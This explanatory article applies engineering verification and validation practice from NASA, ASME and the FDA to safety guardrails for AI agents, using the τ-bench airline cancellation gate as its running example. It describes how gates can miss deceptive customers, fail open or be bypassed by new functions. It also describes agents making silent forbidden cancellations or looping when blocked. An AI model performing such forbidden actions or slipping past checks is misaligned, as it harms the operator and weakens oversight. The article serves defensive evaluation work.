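# Verification and Validation of Safety Tools for AI Agents

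## What verification and validation mean for agent safety tools

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers carry out before they rely on a product. Verification means checking whether the product meets its specification, the written or formal statement of what it must do. Validation means checking whether it serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it. The safety tools that companies put around the AI agents they deploy need both checks, because a tool can meet its specification and still leave its users no safer.

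An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on outside systems. These tools are functions, such as one that cancels a booking or deletes a file. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions, and it contains the function's name and arguments. A safety tool, by contrast, is a component added around the agent to prevent harm.

### Where safety tools sit in the agent's loop

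The model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and the user's latest message, and the model writes either a reply or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the task ends or a person takes over. Where a safety tool sits in the loop largely determines what it can catch. A customer's request that an airline's agent cancel a flight illustrates this.

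A classifier is a model that developers train to sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "acceptable". It usually screens the customer's message before the agent reads it, or the agent's reply before the customer reads it. A classifier that receives only text cannot determine whether this ticket qualifies for cancellation, because the request is polite and ordinary either way.

A gate sits further in, between the tool call and its execution, and applies a fixed rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, treat a gate as a function of the proposed call and the current state of the database:

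$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

Reddy and colleagues' gates read the database but don't write to it, and they call no language model. When a gate rejects a call, the harness skips the function and gives the agent a structured reason instead of a result, so that the agent can try something else. If several gates run in sequence, the first rejection blocks the call. The gates fail open, which means that if a gate's own code crashes, the harness logs the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work. A bank might reasonably choose the opposite. Either choice can satisfy the same cancellation rule, so a buyer should find out which way a gate fails.

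A reviewer model is a second language model that can check a proposed call at the same point as a gate. It reads the call, often with the surrounding conversation, and returns a verdict. It can judge matters that nobody has managed to write as a rule, such as whether a customer's story counts as a health reason under an insurance policy. But Reddy and colleagues describe a model judge as "another stochastic model call", which may pass a request once and reject the identical request later. They also distinguish gates from reflection, where the agent criticises its own reasoning. Reflection is of little help when a forbidden action has gone through without an error message, because nothing prompts the agent to look again.

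A sandbox isolates the execution step. The function runs in a separate environment, such as a copy of the database or a virtual machine with no network connection, and does not touch the real system. The sandbox limits how far damage can spread but does not evaluate the call. This suits an agent that writes and tests code. It suits the airline agent less well, because changing a copy of the database does not change the customer's real booking.

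Human approval pauses the loop so that a person can review a proposed call before it runs. The protection this gives depends on who that person is. Many customer-service agents must read the details of a change back to the customer and wait for a "yes", which protects against misunderstandings but not against a customer who wants something the company forbids.

People in the field use "guardrail" for any safety tool that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block or change them. Gates are guardrails, as are classifiers and reviewer models that can block. A sandbox is a safety tool but not a guardrail in this sense.

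### Two traditions with the same two words

The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "Am I building the right product?" Lecture slides from UC Irvine repeat these questions and also give narrower, formal definitions from Boehm's 1984 article on the subject, which define validation as evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements. Under that definition, a gate that matched an incorrect requirements document would pass validation. Asking whether it is the right product would expose that mistake, which is probably why engineers remember the questions better than the definitions.

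Engineers who build computer simulations use the same terms for a different purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model or simulation complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how far it is "an accurate representation of the real world" from the perspective of its intended uses. NASA originally developed the standard in response to a 2004 report, and took account of the findings on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It was concerned about people making decisions that affect human safety based on simulations that had not been properly checked.

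ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines simulation verification even more strictly, as assessing how closely the numerical solution approaches the exact solution of the mathematical model. Model validation then compares the simulation's result with experimental measurements. ASME warns that these concepts are "distinctly different from the systems engineering concepts" of the same name.

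Verification and validation mean different things for a product and for a simulation of it. A systems engineer verifies a heat shield by checking it against its requirements for mass, thickness and the temperature it must withstand, and validates it by finding out whether it protects a capsule during reentry. A simulation engineer verifies a computer model of the shield by checking that the program solves the heat equation accurately, and validates the model by comparing its predicted temperatures with sensor readings. Product validation tests usefulness, but simulation validation tests accuracy, so a model that correctly predicts that a bad shield will burn through is still valid.

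Both senses are in use even within NASA. The agency's software handbook, which belongs to the product tradition, discusses validating requirements with questions such as "can the user do this", without any comparison to physical measurements. Readers who see "validated" in a vendor's report have to work out which sense the vendor meant.

### Why a safety tool needs both

A cancellation gate is a product with written requirements, and people expect it to reduce wrongful cancellations, so Boehm's two questions apply to it unchanged.

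But developers usually test a new gate on a benchmark before trying it on paying customers. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer and an invented database stands in for the airline's. The benchmark simulates deployment, and its accuracy is separate from the quality of the gate. An accurate benchmark can show that a gate is useless, just as an accurate model can show that a heat shield will fail. Worse, a poor benchmark can make a useless gate look good. If a gate raises the agent's score, the developers have measured an improvement in a simulated airline. To conclude that the gate would also help a real airline, they need evidence that the simulation resembles it in the respects that matter to the gate.

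The clause about intended uses in NASA's definition does a lot of work here. The same benchmark could be accurate enough to show whether a gate copes with a customer who lies about a booking date, and tell us almost nothing about how many real customers lie. Asking whether a benchmark is valid, full stop, has no good answer. (ASME's term for the relation between a model and the requirements of its intended use is context of use.)

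ASME's definition of verification transfers poorly to agent safety tools because a simulated conversation has no exact mathematical solution to compare it with. NASA's broader definition still applies, since a benchmark's designers specify how its database, simulated customers and scoring should behave, and others can check whether they do. Two other terms from NASA's standard are also useful. A referent is the data, knowledge or system against which people compare a simulation. For a simulated airline, the natural referent would be recordings and logs from a real one. Conceptual validation means checking, before comparing any results, whether a design adequately represents the real world. A gate's developers can do this too, by comparing its specification with the real problem before they measure outcomes.

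### The airline agent of the τ-bench family

The τ-bench family of benchmarks comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The original τ-bench (2024) had two settings, a retail shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both and added a third, telephone support. The airline makes a good running example because its rules are short and an agent's mistakes there are easy to picture.

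Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six functions that read from the database and six that write to it, and the benchmark has 50 tasks. The agent's instructions include a policy of a few pages that covers booking, changes, cancellation and compensation. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. It must refuse requests that violate the policy, and it may transfer the customer to a human agent only when its functions can't handle the request.

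The rules on cancellation go as follows. The agent first obtains the customer's user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer the call. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
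- the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason, which means health or weather.

The simulation's clock is set to 15:00 on 15 May 2024. A basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 the previous day is 21 hours old, so the agent may cancel it. If the ticket was booked at noon that day, it is 27 hours old, and the agent must refuse to cancel it if it has no insurance and the airline has not cancelled the flight.

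The software enforces none of this. The policy includes the warning that "the API does not check that cancellation rules are met". If the agent calls the cancellation function on the 27-hour-old ticket, the function cancels the ticket and reports success. Reddy and colleagues call such functions policy-permissive and call the resulting errors silent, because the operator sees no error in the transcript even though the database is wrong. In the retail shop, by contrast, the cancellation function checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is acceptable, and returns an error if either check fails.

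A second language model plays the customer. Its script gives the reason for the call, what the customer does and doesn't know, and instructions for how to behave. In one script, the customer wants to book the same flight as a recent trip and bring a companion, but must drop the companion if the price goes above $500. The simulated customer must not invent facts, must reveal information bit by bit as the agent asks for it, and ends the conversation with a special marker once the goal is met.

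At the end of each task, the evaluator compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. If the task requires it, the evaluator also checks that the agent gave the customer the right information. The agent gets no credit for being polite or for confidently saying that all is well. When the customer asks for something forbidden, the correct final state is often an unchanged database, so an agent that simply refuses can get full marks.

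Since agents behave differently from run to run, users of the benchmark repeat each task and report a figure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts. With *n* attempts at a task and *c* successes, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five has a pass^1 of 80%, a pass^2 of 60% (six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure) and a pass^5 of zero. For a safety tool the higher values of *k* are often more telling than the average, since an airline wants the rule to hold every time.

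In τ²-bench's airline setting, the simulated customer can only talk, but in the telephone setting the customer also has functions, for instance to turn off airplane mode on a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Barres and colleagues build the telephone tasks from small parts, each with functions that create a fault, functions that repair it and a test that the repair worked. Combining the parts yields 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms for every task that the faults persist until all the repair steps are done and that the tests pass afterwards. This is an unusually thorough verification of the benchmark, in NASA's sense of the term.

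People wrote the airline tasks, and those tasks have a worse record. According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Barres and colleagues corrected tasks for τ²-bench, then had two annotators check each of 100 airline conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. In 13, the customer made an error serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task. A later version, τ³-Bench, came out on 18 March 2026 according to Barres's website, and Sierra has added many more fixes from outside users.

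Almost all of this checking is verification. The annotators looked mainly at whether the simulated customer followed its guidelines and script, but it could do so perfectly and still behave unlike real airline customers. They also judged whether its messages were natural and consistent, which is closer to validation, but they had no recordings of real passengers to compare the conversations with.

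The benchmark has also become easier for the best agents. In 2025 Barres and colleagues measured a pass^1 of 56% in the airline setting for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sierra now reports that frontier models routinely exceed 80% in all three settings. A gate that prevents many failures in a weak agent may prevent far fewer in a strong one, so any claim about what the gate achieves depends on the model inside the agent.

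### Four cases for one gate

Suppose the airline wants a gate on the cancellation function. Its specification could come straight from the policy. For a reservation *r*, the gate allows the call exactly when

$$\neg F(r) \land \big(A(r) \le 24\text{ h} \;\lor\; C(r) \;\lor\; B(r) \;\lor\; I(r)\big)$$

where *F* means that the customer has flown some part of the trip, *A* is the age of the booking, *C* means that the airline cancelled the flight, *B* means business class, and *I* means that the customer's insurance covers the reason. Most of these are facts in the database. The customer's reason is only a statement in the conversation, so *I* is already a weak spot: a gate can look up whether insurance exists and has no record from which to learn whether the customer is really ill.

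Whether the gate's code matches this formula and whether the gate does any good are separate matters, which leaves four possible combinations.

| | Outcomes improve | Outcomes do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate meets its specification** | A customer gives a false time; the gate reads the database and blocks the cancellation (task 48, Reddy and colleagues) | A gate blocks a forbidden call, and the agent keeps running into the block until the task fails (task 39, Reddy and colleagues) |
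| **Gate fails its specification** | The specification leaves out the rule on flown trips, and the programmer enforces it anyway (invented example) | A coding error blocks corrected requests that the shop's own software would accept (retail gates, Reddy and colleagues) |

Tests that a developer derives from the specification can show whether the gate meets that specification. They can't show whether the gate improves outcomes, so the developer also has to compare outcomes with and without it.

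In Task 48, the gate works as its developer would hope. The customer gives a false timestamp to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reminding the agent of the policy wouldn't help, because an agent that believes the customer will apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. The gate looks up the reservation instead of relying on the customer's claim, and rejects the cancellation call. The agents that Reddy and colleagues tested on this task almost never succeeded without the gates and succeeded every time with them.

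On task 39, a gate from the same set of four also correctly stops forbidden calls. The agent then keeps repeating itself instead of finding a permitted way forward, and all five attempts fail. The gate has helped if its purpose is to keep forbidden changes out of the database, but it has achieved nothing on this task if the airline bought it to get customers the right outcome. A less ambiguous example of a correct gate that doesn't help is one around a function that already enforces the same rule, as in the retail shop.

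The retail gates that Reddy and colleagues tested did slightly worse than that. When the agent corrected a failed request, a bug in the gate would block the corrected version, which the shop's software would have accepted. Successful runs fell from 40 out of 64 to 37. A drop that small could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to the bug. Tests against the specification should have caught the bug before any benchmark run.

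In the remaining combination, a gate violates its specification but still helps. This probably happens fairly often where the programmer knows the business better than the person who wrote the specification. Suppose the author of the specification copies out the four conditions for cancelling but forgets the sentence about trips that the customer has partly flown, so the specification allows the agent to cancel a business-class return ticket after the outbound flight. The programmer remembers the rule and adds a check for it. Every test that follows the specification will report this check as a defect, even though it spares the airline refunds on half-used tickets. The specification should be corrected, since changing the code to match it would make the airline worse off, but a tester who has only the specification cannot know that.

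## Stating what the tool is for and how much evidence it needs

Before anyone tests the airline's cancellation gate, someone has to decide what the results will be used for and how good they need to be. Otherwise the developer will stop when the budget runs out or the numbers look good, and neither has much to do with whether the airline can rely on the gate. Engineers who simulate medical devices have a procedure for this decision, the ASME standard V&V 40 (2018). ASME's earlier standards covered how to verify and validate a simulation. In *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides that predates V&V 40, the committee explained that the new standard would cover "how much" of that work a given use requires.

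### The steps of V&V 40

One of the committee's examples is a simulation of blood flowing through a pump. The manufacturer wants to predict whether the pump will damage the blood or cause clots.

The manufacturer starts with the question of interest, the decision or concern the simulation will help to settle. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pathmanathan (2024) advises that this question should be about the real world and not the model. He gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad. For the pump, a usable question might be whether blood damage stays below a stated limit at the highest pump speed.

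The manufacturer next defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. It describes what it will simulate, how it will use the output, and what other evidence it will consult. Relying on the simulation alone is a different context of use from also running bench tests with real blood, even though the software is identical.

Two ratings then determine the risk, which rises with either one. Model influence is how much the simulation contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the result would be if the answer were wrong. Both depend on how the manufacturer uses the simulation, so the same code can be low-risk in one project and high-risk in another.

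The risk determines the credibility goals. ASME's committee divided credibility into factors (a 2014 draft had twelve) and ranked the possible activities under each from least to most rigorous. For example, an engineer comparing simulated with measured results can look at the two side by side, calculate the differences, account for the uncertainty in either the measurements or the simulation as well, or account for the uncertainty in both. The manufacturer chooses the level of rigor for each factor before it collects the evidence.

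If the manufacturer can't carry out the resulting plan, it can change the context of use, for example by adding those bench tests. It then relies less on the simulation, which reduces the risk and therefore lowers the goals. This is a legitimate way to lower the goals, whereas quietly lowering them for the original use is not.

### What the FDA and NASA do differently

The FDA's 2023 guidance, which Pathmanathan was presenting, is final and follows V&V 40 closely. It covers models built from physics or other first principles, not purely statistical or machine-learning models, so nobody can cite it as a rule for language models. But two of its additions to V&V 40 are useful to people who test guardrails.

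According to Pathmanathan, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will compare the model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA takes a wider view and recognises eight kinds of evidence, including comparisons with results in living subjects and with data from whole populations. The wider view also suits guardrails, because much of what their developers can learn comes from old logs and trial deployments.

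The other addition is a judgement of adequacy before the study as well as after it. The manufacturer has to argue in advance that the planned evidence, if everything goes as expected, would be enough for the decision. This catches studies that could not have settled the matter even if they succeeded. Suppose the airline wants 95% confidence that its gate lets through fewer than 1% of forbidden cancellations. If the gate makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the airline can rule out an error rate of *f* or more when

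$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05$$

For *f* = 1%, this takes 299 trials. Even if all 50 of τ²-bench's airline tasks included a forbidden cancellation, a perfect score would only rule out error rates above about 5.8%. Running each task six times produces 300 conversations, but they are not 300 independent trials because they involve the same 50 situations.

The FDA lets a manufacturer that missed some of its study goals argue afterward that the results are still adequate. This leaves room for excuses, but the manufacturer must at least write its argument next to the goals it missed.

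FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a proposal for drug makers, sets out seven steps for evaluating an AI model: define the question of interest, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan the evidence, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations, and decide whether the model is adequate. The FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40. It released the document as a draft in January 2025. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as still awaiting completion, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm client alert from late August, still refers to it as a draft.

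Two hypothetical cases in the draft show how risk depends on the context of use. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model inspects photographs of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume is also serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

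NASA uses a finer grid, a criticality matrix with five levels of influence, from negligible to controlling, and five of consequence, from negligible to catastrophic. Projects in the red cells are clear candidates for following NASA's whole simulation standard. For projects in the yellow cells, managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to follow it, and for those in the green cells there is no strong reason to require it. The matrix gives consequence more weight than influence. A simulation that is the only evidence for a decision falls in a green cell if the consequences are negligible, but one that hardly matters to the decision falls in a yellow cell if the consequences are catastrophic.

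NASA also defines the boundaries between levels more concretely than the FDA does. It rates influence by how much data exists from the real system, from similar systems and from other models. It recommends that projects agree on numerical limits for each level of consequence, such as treating a cost above 15% of the programme's budget as catastrophic. An airline could define its levels of consequence by monthly losses from wrongful refunds, which would reduce later disputes.

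### Adapting the procedure to a tool that acts

The procedure applies to benchmarks with almost no adaptation, because a benchmark is a model that informs a decision, in this case whether to deploy the gate. The benchmark's influence on that decision is high if the developers have no other evidence, and lower if they also run a small trial with real customers.

This way of rating influence works less well for a guardrail that can block a call, because nobody weighs its verdict against other evidence before it takes effect. Nearly every such guardrail would be rated as having controlling influence, so the rating would not distinguish between them. It makes more sense to rate a guardrail by what would still prevent or undo the harm if its verdict were wrong, such as a spending limit or a delay before payment. These backups count only if they can succeed where the guardrail fails. A reviewer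 model given the same false information as the agent may well make the same mistake.

The FDA is considering something similar for medical software. Its discussion paper of August 2026 rates software built on generative AI by what it does and by the consequence of relying on an incorrect output. Covington describes the first scale as running from giving information to acting autonomously. The paper has no regulatory force, and the agency stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but complains that manufacturers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either. Listing the remaining backups would partly address that complaint, since an auditor can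 check whether a backup such as a payment delay exists.

Consequence also needs adapting because a guardrail can make two kinds of error. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to count the harm of sending patients to a doctor unnecessarily as well as the harm of failing to send them. For a guardrail, the equivalent measures are the false positive rate (the share of acceptable actions it blocks) and the false negative rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through). A single rating for "an incorrect decision" would hide the difference between making a customer phone the airline and losing money the airline can't recover.

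Finally, an agent reacts to being blocked, unlike blood, which behaves the same whether or not someone has simulated it. On task 39, the agent got stuck after the gate blocked it. Developers therefore can't tell from the gate's error rates alone what happens to customers, so they have to test the gate and the agent together. The FDA similarly says that when a person works with an AI model, the evaluation should cover how well they perform together.

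### Two claims with thresholds

Once the developers have rated the risk, they can write down the two claims they need to demonstrate, one for verification and one for validation.

The conformance claim is that the tool meets its specification. It should include the versions of the tool and the specification, and what happens when the tool breaks down. For a gate with a fixed rule and few conditions, the threshold can be zero errors across all combinations of those conditions. A reviewer model's verdicts vary, so its developers have to set a maximum error rate and specify how confident they want to be that the true rate is below it.

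The outcome claim is that the tool improves something people care about. It has to specify the outcome, the users, the agent and the alternative the tool is compared with. Vendors are most likely to leave out the alternative, and the result can depend on it. A gate may look excellent compared with no protection but add nothing for an airline whose staff already approve every refund. Another airline may already have a gate and want to know whether a new one is better. Each of these three comparisons needs its own evidence.

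A threshold for the outcome can come from a rough calculation of costs. Let *p* be the share of refund calls that the policy forbids, *L* the loss from paying a forbidden refund and *K* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. With a false positive rate α and a false negative rate β, and ignoring the gate's running costs, the gate pays for itself if

$$p(1-\beta)L > (1-p)\,\alpha K$$

Suppose an airline's agent makes 10,000 refund calls, of which 200 are forbidden. We use an invented loss of \$300 for each forbidden refund and a cost of \$30 for each wrongful block. A gate that lets through 5% of the forbidden calls stops 190 of them and saves \$57,000, so it could block up to 19% of the legitimate calls before the savings disappeared. If the airline switches to a better agent that makes only 20 forbidden calls, the same gate saves \$5,700, and the limit drops to 1.9%. The claim has to name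 the agent because the gate's savings depend on how many forbidden calls the agent makes.

Most airlines would want to do much better than break even. They should also fix the threshold before testing, because a developer who has seen the results can nearly always find some measure that improved, or decide that a 4% false positive rate is acceptable.

### A refund gate and a logger

Suppose the airline pays the refund as soon as the agent cancels a ticket and cannot recover the money. The airline is considering either the cancellation gate, with no other safeguard to back it up, or a logger. The logger records each cancellation after it has gone through, checks it against the same rule and alerts staff if the agent broke the rule.

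The gate can't check an insured customer's reason for cancelling, so no amount of testing will support a claim about insured tickets. The airline can narrow the context of use, as V&V 40 allows, so that the gate decides only on uninsured tickets and staff handle the rest.

The ratings and thresholds below are invented, but an airline could fill in its own in the same way. The colours come from NASA's matrix, and influence is rated according to which backups remain.

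| | Refund gate | Logger |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the airline avoid paying forbidden refunds while eligible customers still get theirs? | How soon do staff discover that the agent is paying forbidden refunds? |
| Context of use | Decides alone on uninsured tickets | Alerts staff, who also check a random sample of cancellations |
| Influence | Controlling | Minor |
| Consequence | Significant | Significant |
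| Colour | Red | Yellow |
| Conformance threshold | No errors in any of the 16 combinations of the four remaining conditions; blocks the call whenever its own code crashes | No missing records in 10,000 replayed calls; an alert for every forbidden one |
| Alternative | No tool | Monthly audit without the logger |
| Outcome threshold | At least 90% fewer forbidden refunds; at most 1 percentage point fewer eligible customers receive their refund | Median time to discovery of two working days or less; no more than 20 alerts a day |

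The consequence is the same for both because the same money is at stake. This follows the FDA's draft, which bases decision consequence on the decision, regardless of how anyone uses the model. The gate's limit of one percentage point comes from the cost calculation, which shows that at that level the gate would still pay for itself with the better agent.

The logger's rating depends on the random sample. A person looks into each alert, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes to deal with, but nobody looks when the logger sends no alert. Without the sample, the absence of alerts would be the airline's only reason to believe that all is well. The logger's influence would then be controlling, and its rating would be red, like the gate's. The sample does the same job as the separate measurement of vials in the FDA's example, and the airline should keep it even if the logger works well for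 months.

The two tools also differ in when the evidence has to be ready. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. That approach would be reasonable for the logger. Once it passes its conformance tests, the airline can switch it on, continue the monthly audit and find out over the following months whether staff discover problems sooner. The approach would be a bad one for the gate, because by the time monitoring reveals an error, the airline has already lost the money it refunded.

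### Ariane 5

Claims this specific are tedious to write, but they are needed because a tool that has worked well in one setting is not thereby proven for another. The standard warning is the European rocket Ariane 5, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch on 4 June 1996.

Ariane 5's engineers had reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. Its software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had protected some conversions against overflow, but not this one, because the value could never get that large on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in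 the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme angle.

The good evidence for the software applied only to Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so testing against it could not have exposed the fault. The project also left the real unit out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered the unit already qualified. The routine that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept it running to match Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

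A cancellation gate can fail in much the same way. If a partner airline adopts it and stores booking times in local time instead of UTC, the 24-hour rule will be off by several hours. If the original airline gives its agent a new function that exchanges a ticket for a cheaper one and refunds the difference, the agent can refund money without making a cancellation call for the gate to check. In both cases, the old test results remain correct for the old setting, and the code still meets its specification.

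## Checking that the specification describes the real hazard

Ariane 5's engineers reused software whose specification did not describe their rocket. A specification can also be wrong about the product it was written for. This happened with the braking logic of the Airbus A320, which contributed to the crash of a Lufthansa flight in Warsaw on 14 September 1993.

After touchdown, an A320 slows down with wheel brakes, engine thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers and spoilers can cause a crash if they deploy in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened during the climb of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore kept the reversers and spoilers locked until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. To unlock the spoilers, it required either weight on both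 main landing gear legs or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. To unlock the reversers, it required weight on both legs, regardless of wheel speed.

In Warsaw the crew expected a crosswind and came in with one wing low. The aircraft landed fast on a wet runway, and its right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before its left. Until then the left gear carried no weight, and the right wheels skimmed over the water without reaching the required speed, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in a shifting wind, but also cited design features that limited the use of the braking systems.

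The software met its specification. The specification had to define "on the ground", and its definition fitted ordinary landings.

### Why this check comes first

A team should catch such a mistake during conceptual validation. NASA (2024) grades the validation of a simulation from 0 to 4. For level 1, the developers must have stated the problem clearly, and their requirements and specifications must be correct and address it sufficiently. Levels 2 to 4 also require comparisons with data, from a similar system at level 2 and from the real system in operation at level 4. A simulation that fails level 1 can't reach a higher level, however well its output matches the measurements.

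A simulation that matches reality still needs further justification, because the match covers only the conditions that somebody measured. For example, every landing in which both main landing gear legs came down together would have confirmed the A320's definition of landing.

NASA's (2026) handbook on applying the standard describes the review that decides whether a design passes. The developers hold this review with the customer before anyone builds the simulation. They must show that the design reflects the real system acceptably, as far as they can tell without data, that it serves the stated use, and that it can be built and verified within the budget and schedule. For a gate, the design is the rule, and the customer is whoever owns the policy, such as the airline's refunds department. An instruction like "reject suspicious cancellations" would fail the review because no one could verify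 it.

A formal proof that a gate's code matches its rule does not make this review unnecessary, because the rule itself may be wrong.

### From hazards to rules

A gate's developers can prepare for the review by listing the hazards, tracing each one to a rule, identifying any that have no rule, and testing every rule on harmless cases that resemble harmful ones.

The list should draw on more than the policy document, which contains only the hazards its author thought of. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method, analysts take each action a system can perform and consider how harm could follow if the system performs it wrongly, fails to perform it, or performs it at the wrong moment. For the airline's cancellation function, this identifies forbidden refunds and eligible customers who never get their refunds. It also identifies a hazard that the cancellation rules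 don't mention, in which an agent switching a customer's flight cancels the old booking before securing a seat on the new flight, which then sells out.

Software can produce such lists in bulk. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, applied an automated version of STPA to an agent that handles medical records and obtained 5,138 candidate requirements. To keep their study manageable, they took a random 4% sample and had software condense it, without expert judgement. A hospital would instead need people who know the work to rank the candidates by severity.

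The beginning of a list for the cancellation gate could look like this:

| Hazard | Rule in the gate | Harmless case that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gives a false booking time to get a refund | Age of the booking, read from the database | A customer misremembers the time but booked 20 hours ago |
| A customer has flown out and wants a refund for the whole trip | No part of the trip flown | The airline cancelled the outbound flight, so the customer never left |
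| A customer invents an illness | Insurance covers the reason (the gate can't check the illness) | A customer is ill |
| The agent cancels the wrong one of a customer's two bookings | None | A customer wants to cancel both |
| The agent cancels before it has secured the new seat | None | A customer cancels and decides a day later to book again |

The gate could meet its specification and still let the agent cancel the wrong booking. For each hazard without a rule, the airline can write a rule, rely on another safeguard, or accept the hazard and record that decision. The agent has to read the details back to the customer, who will probably notice if it has the wrong booking, but no rule or other safeguard protects the customer who loses a seat.

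Developers should also be able to trace each requirement back to its reason. The handbook advises them to write down, next to each requirement, the reason for it and the method for verifying it. If the airline later decides to refund unused return flights, whoever maintains the gate can then see which rule depended on the old policy. Developers should remove a rule when its reason no longer applies, since it can still block legitimate calls. Adding rules also does not reliably add benefit. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from their four airline gates to the one on cancellation.

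### One policy sentence and a wrong rule

A rule for a hazard does not help if it means something different from the policy. The sentence "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help" in the airline's policy looks easy to translate into a rule, and Hong and colleagues use it as an example of a verifiable requirement.

Suppose the programmer notices that each reservation lists its flights with their dates. For a reservation *r* whose first flight is on the date $d_1(r)$, the programmer writes that the customer has flown part of the trip exactly when

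$$d_1(r) < \text{today}$$

The programmer then tests the gate with business-class tickets, which the airline would otherwise let customers cancel at any time. The date is 15 May.

| First flight | Programmer expects | Gate's decision | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May, landed | Block | Block | Block |
| 16 May, not yet departed | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 15 May, landed this morning | Allow | Allow | Block |
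| 14 May, cancelled by the airline | Block | Block | Allow |

The gate passes all four tests but gets two of the four cases wrong. A careful programmer would include the flight on 15 May because it lies on the boundary of the rule, but would take the expected answer from the rule itself, which says "before today". The test therefore passes even though the rule is wrong, and a customer who landed at nine in the morning can claim a refund for the whole trip until midnight. The gate also wrongly refuses a refund to the customer whose flight the airline cancelled. The policy has a separate condition for cancelled flights, but it doesn't help this customer because the gate rejects any trip it treats as partly flown.

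A better rule uses the status of each flight. If $s_i(r)$ is the status of the *i*-th flight in the reservation, the customer has flown part of the trip when

$$\exists i:\; s_i(r) \in \{\text{flying}, \text{landed}\}$$

This gets all four cases right. It arguably still goes wrong for a customer who missed the outbound flight, because that flight has landed even though the customer wasn't on it. The refunds department needs to say whether the airline wants to treat that trip as partly flown, since running more tests won't settle the question.

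The expected answers should come from someone who knows the policy and hasn't seen the rule. The refunds department could give its answers for a few dozen real reservations, including odd ones, before the programmer shows it anything. Alternatively, two programmers could translate the sentence independently, and a program could search for reservations on which their rules disagree. If one wrote the date rule and the other wrote the status rule, the search would find both errors. It would miss the customer who never boarded if neither programmer had thought of that case.

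### How often translations go wrong

Several guardrail projects have a language model write the rules, so the model must translate accurately. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were semantically correct, meaning they described the same problem as the original text.

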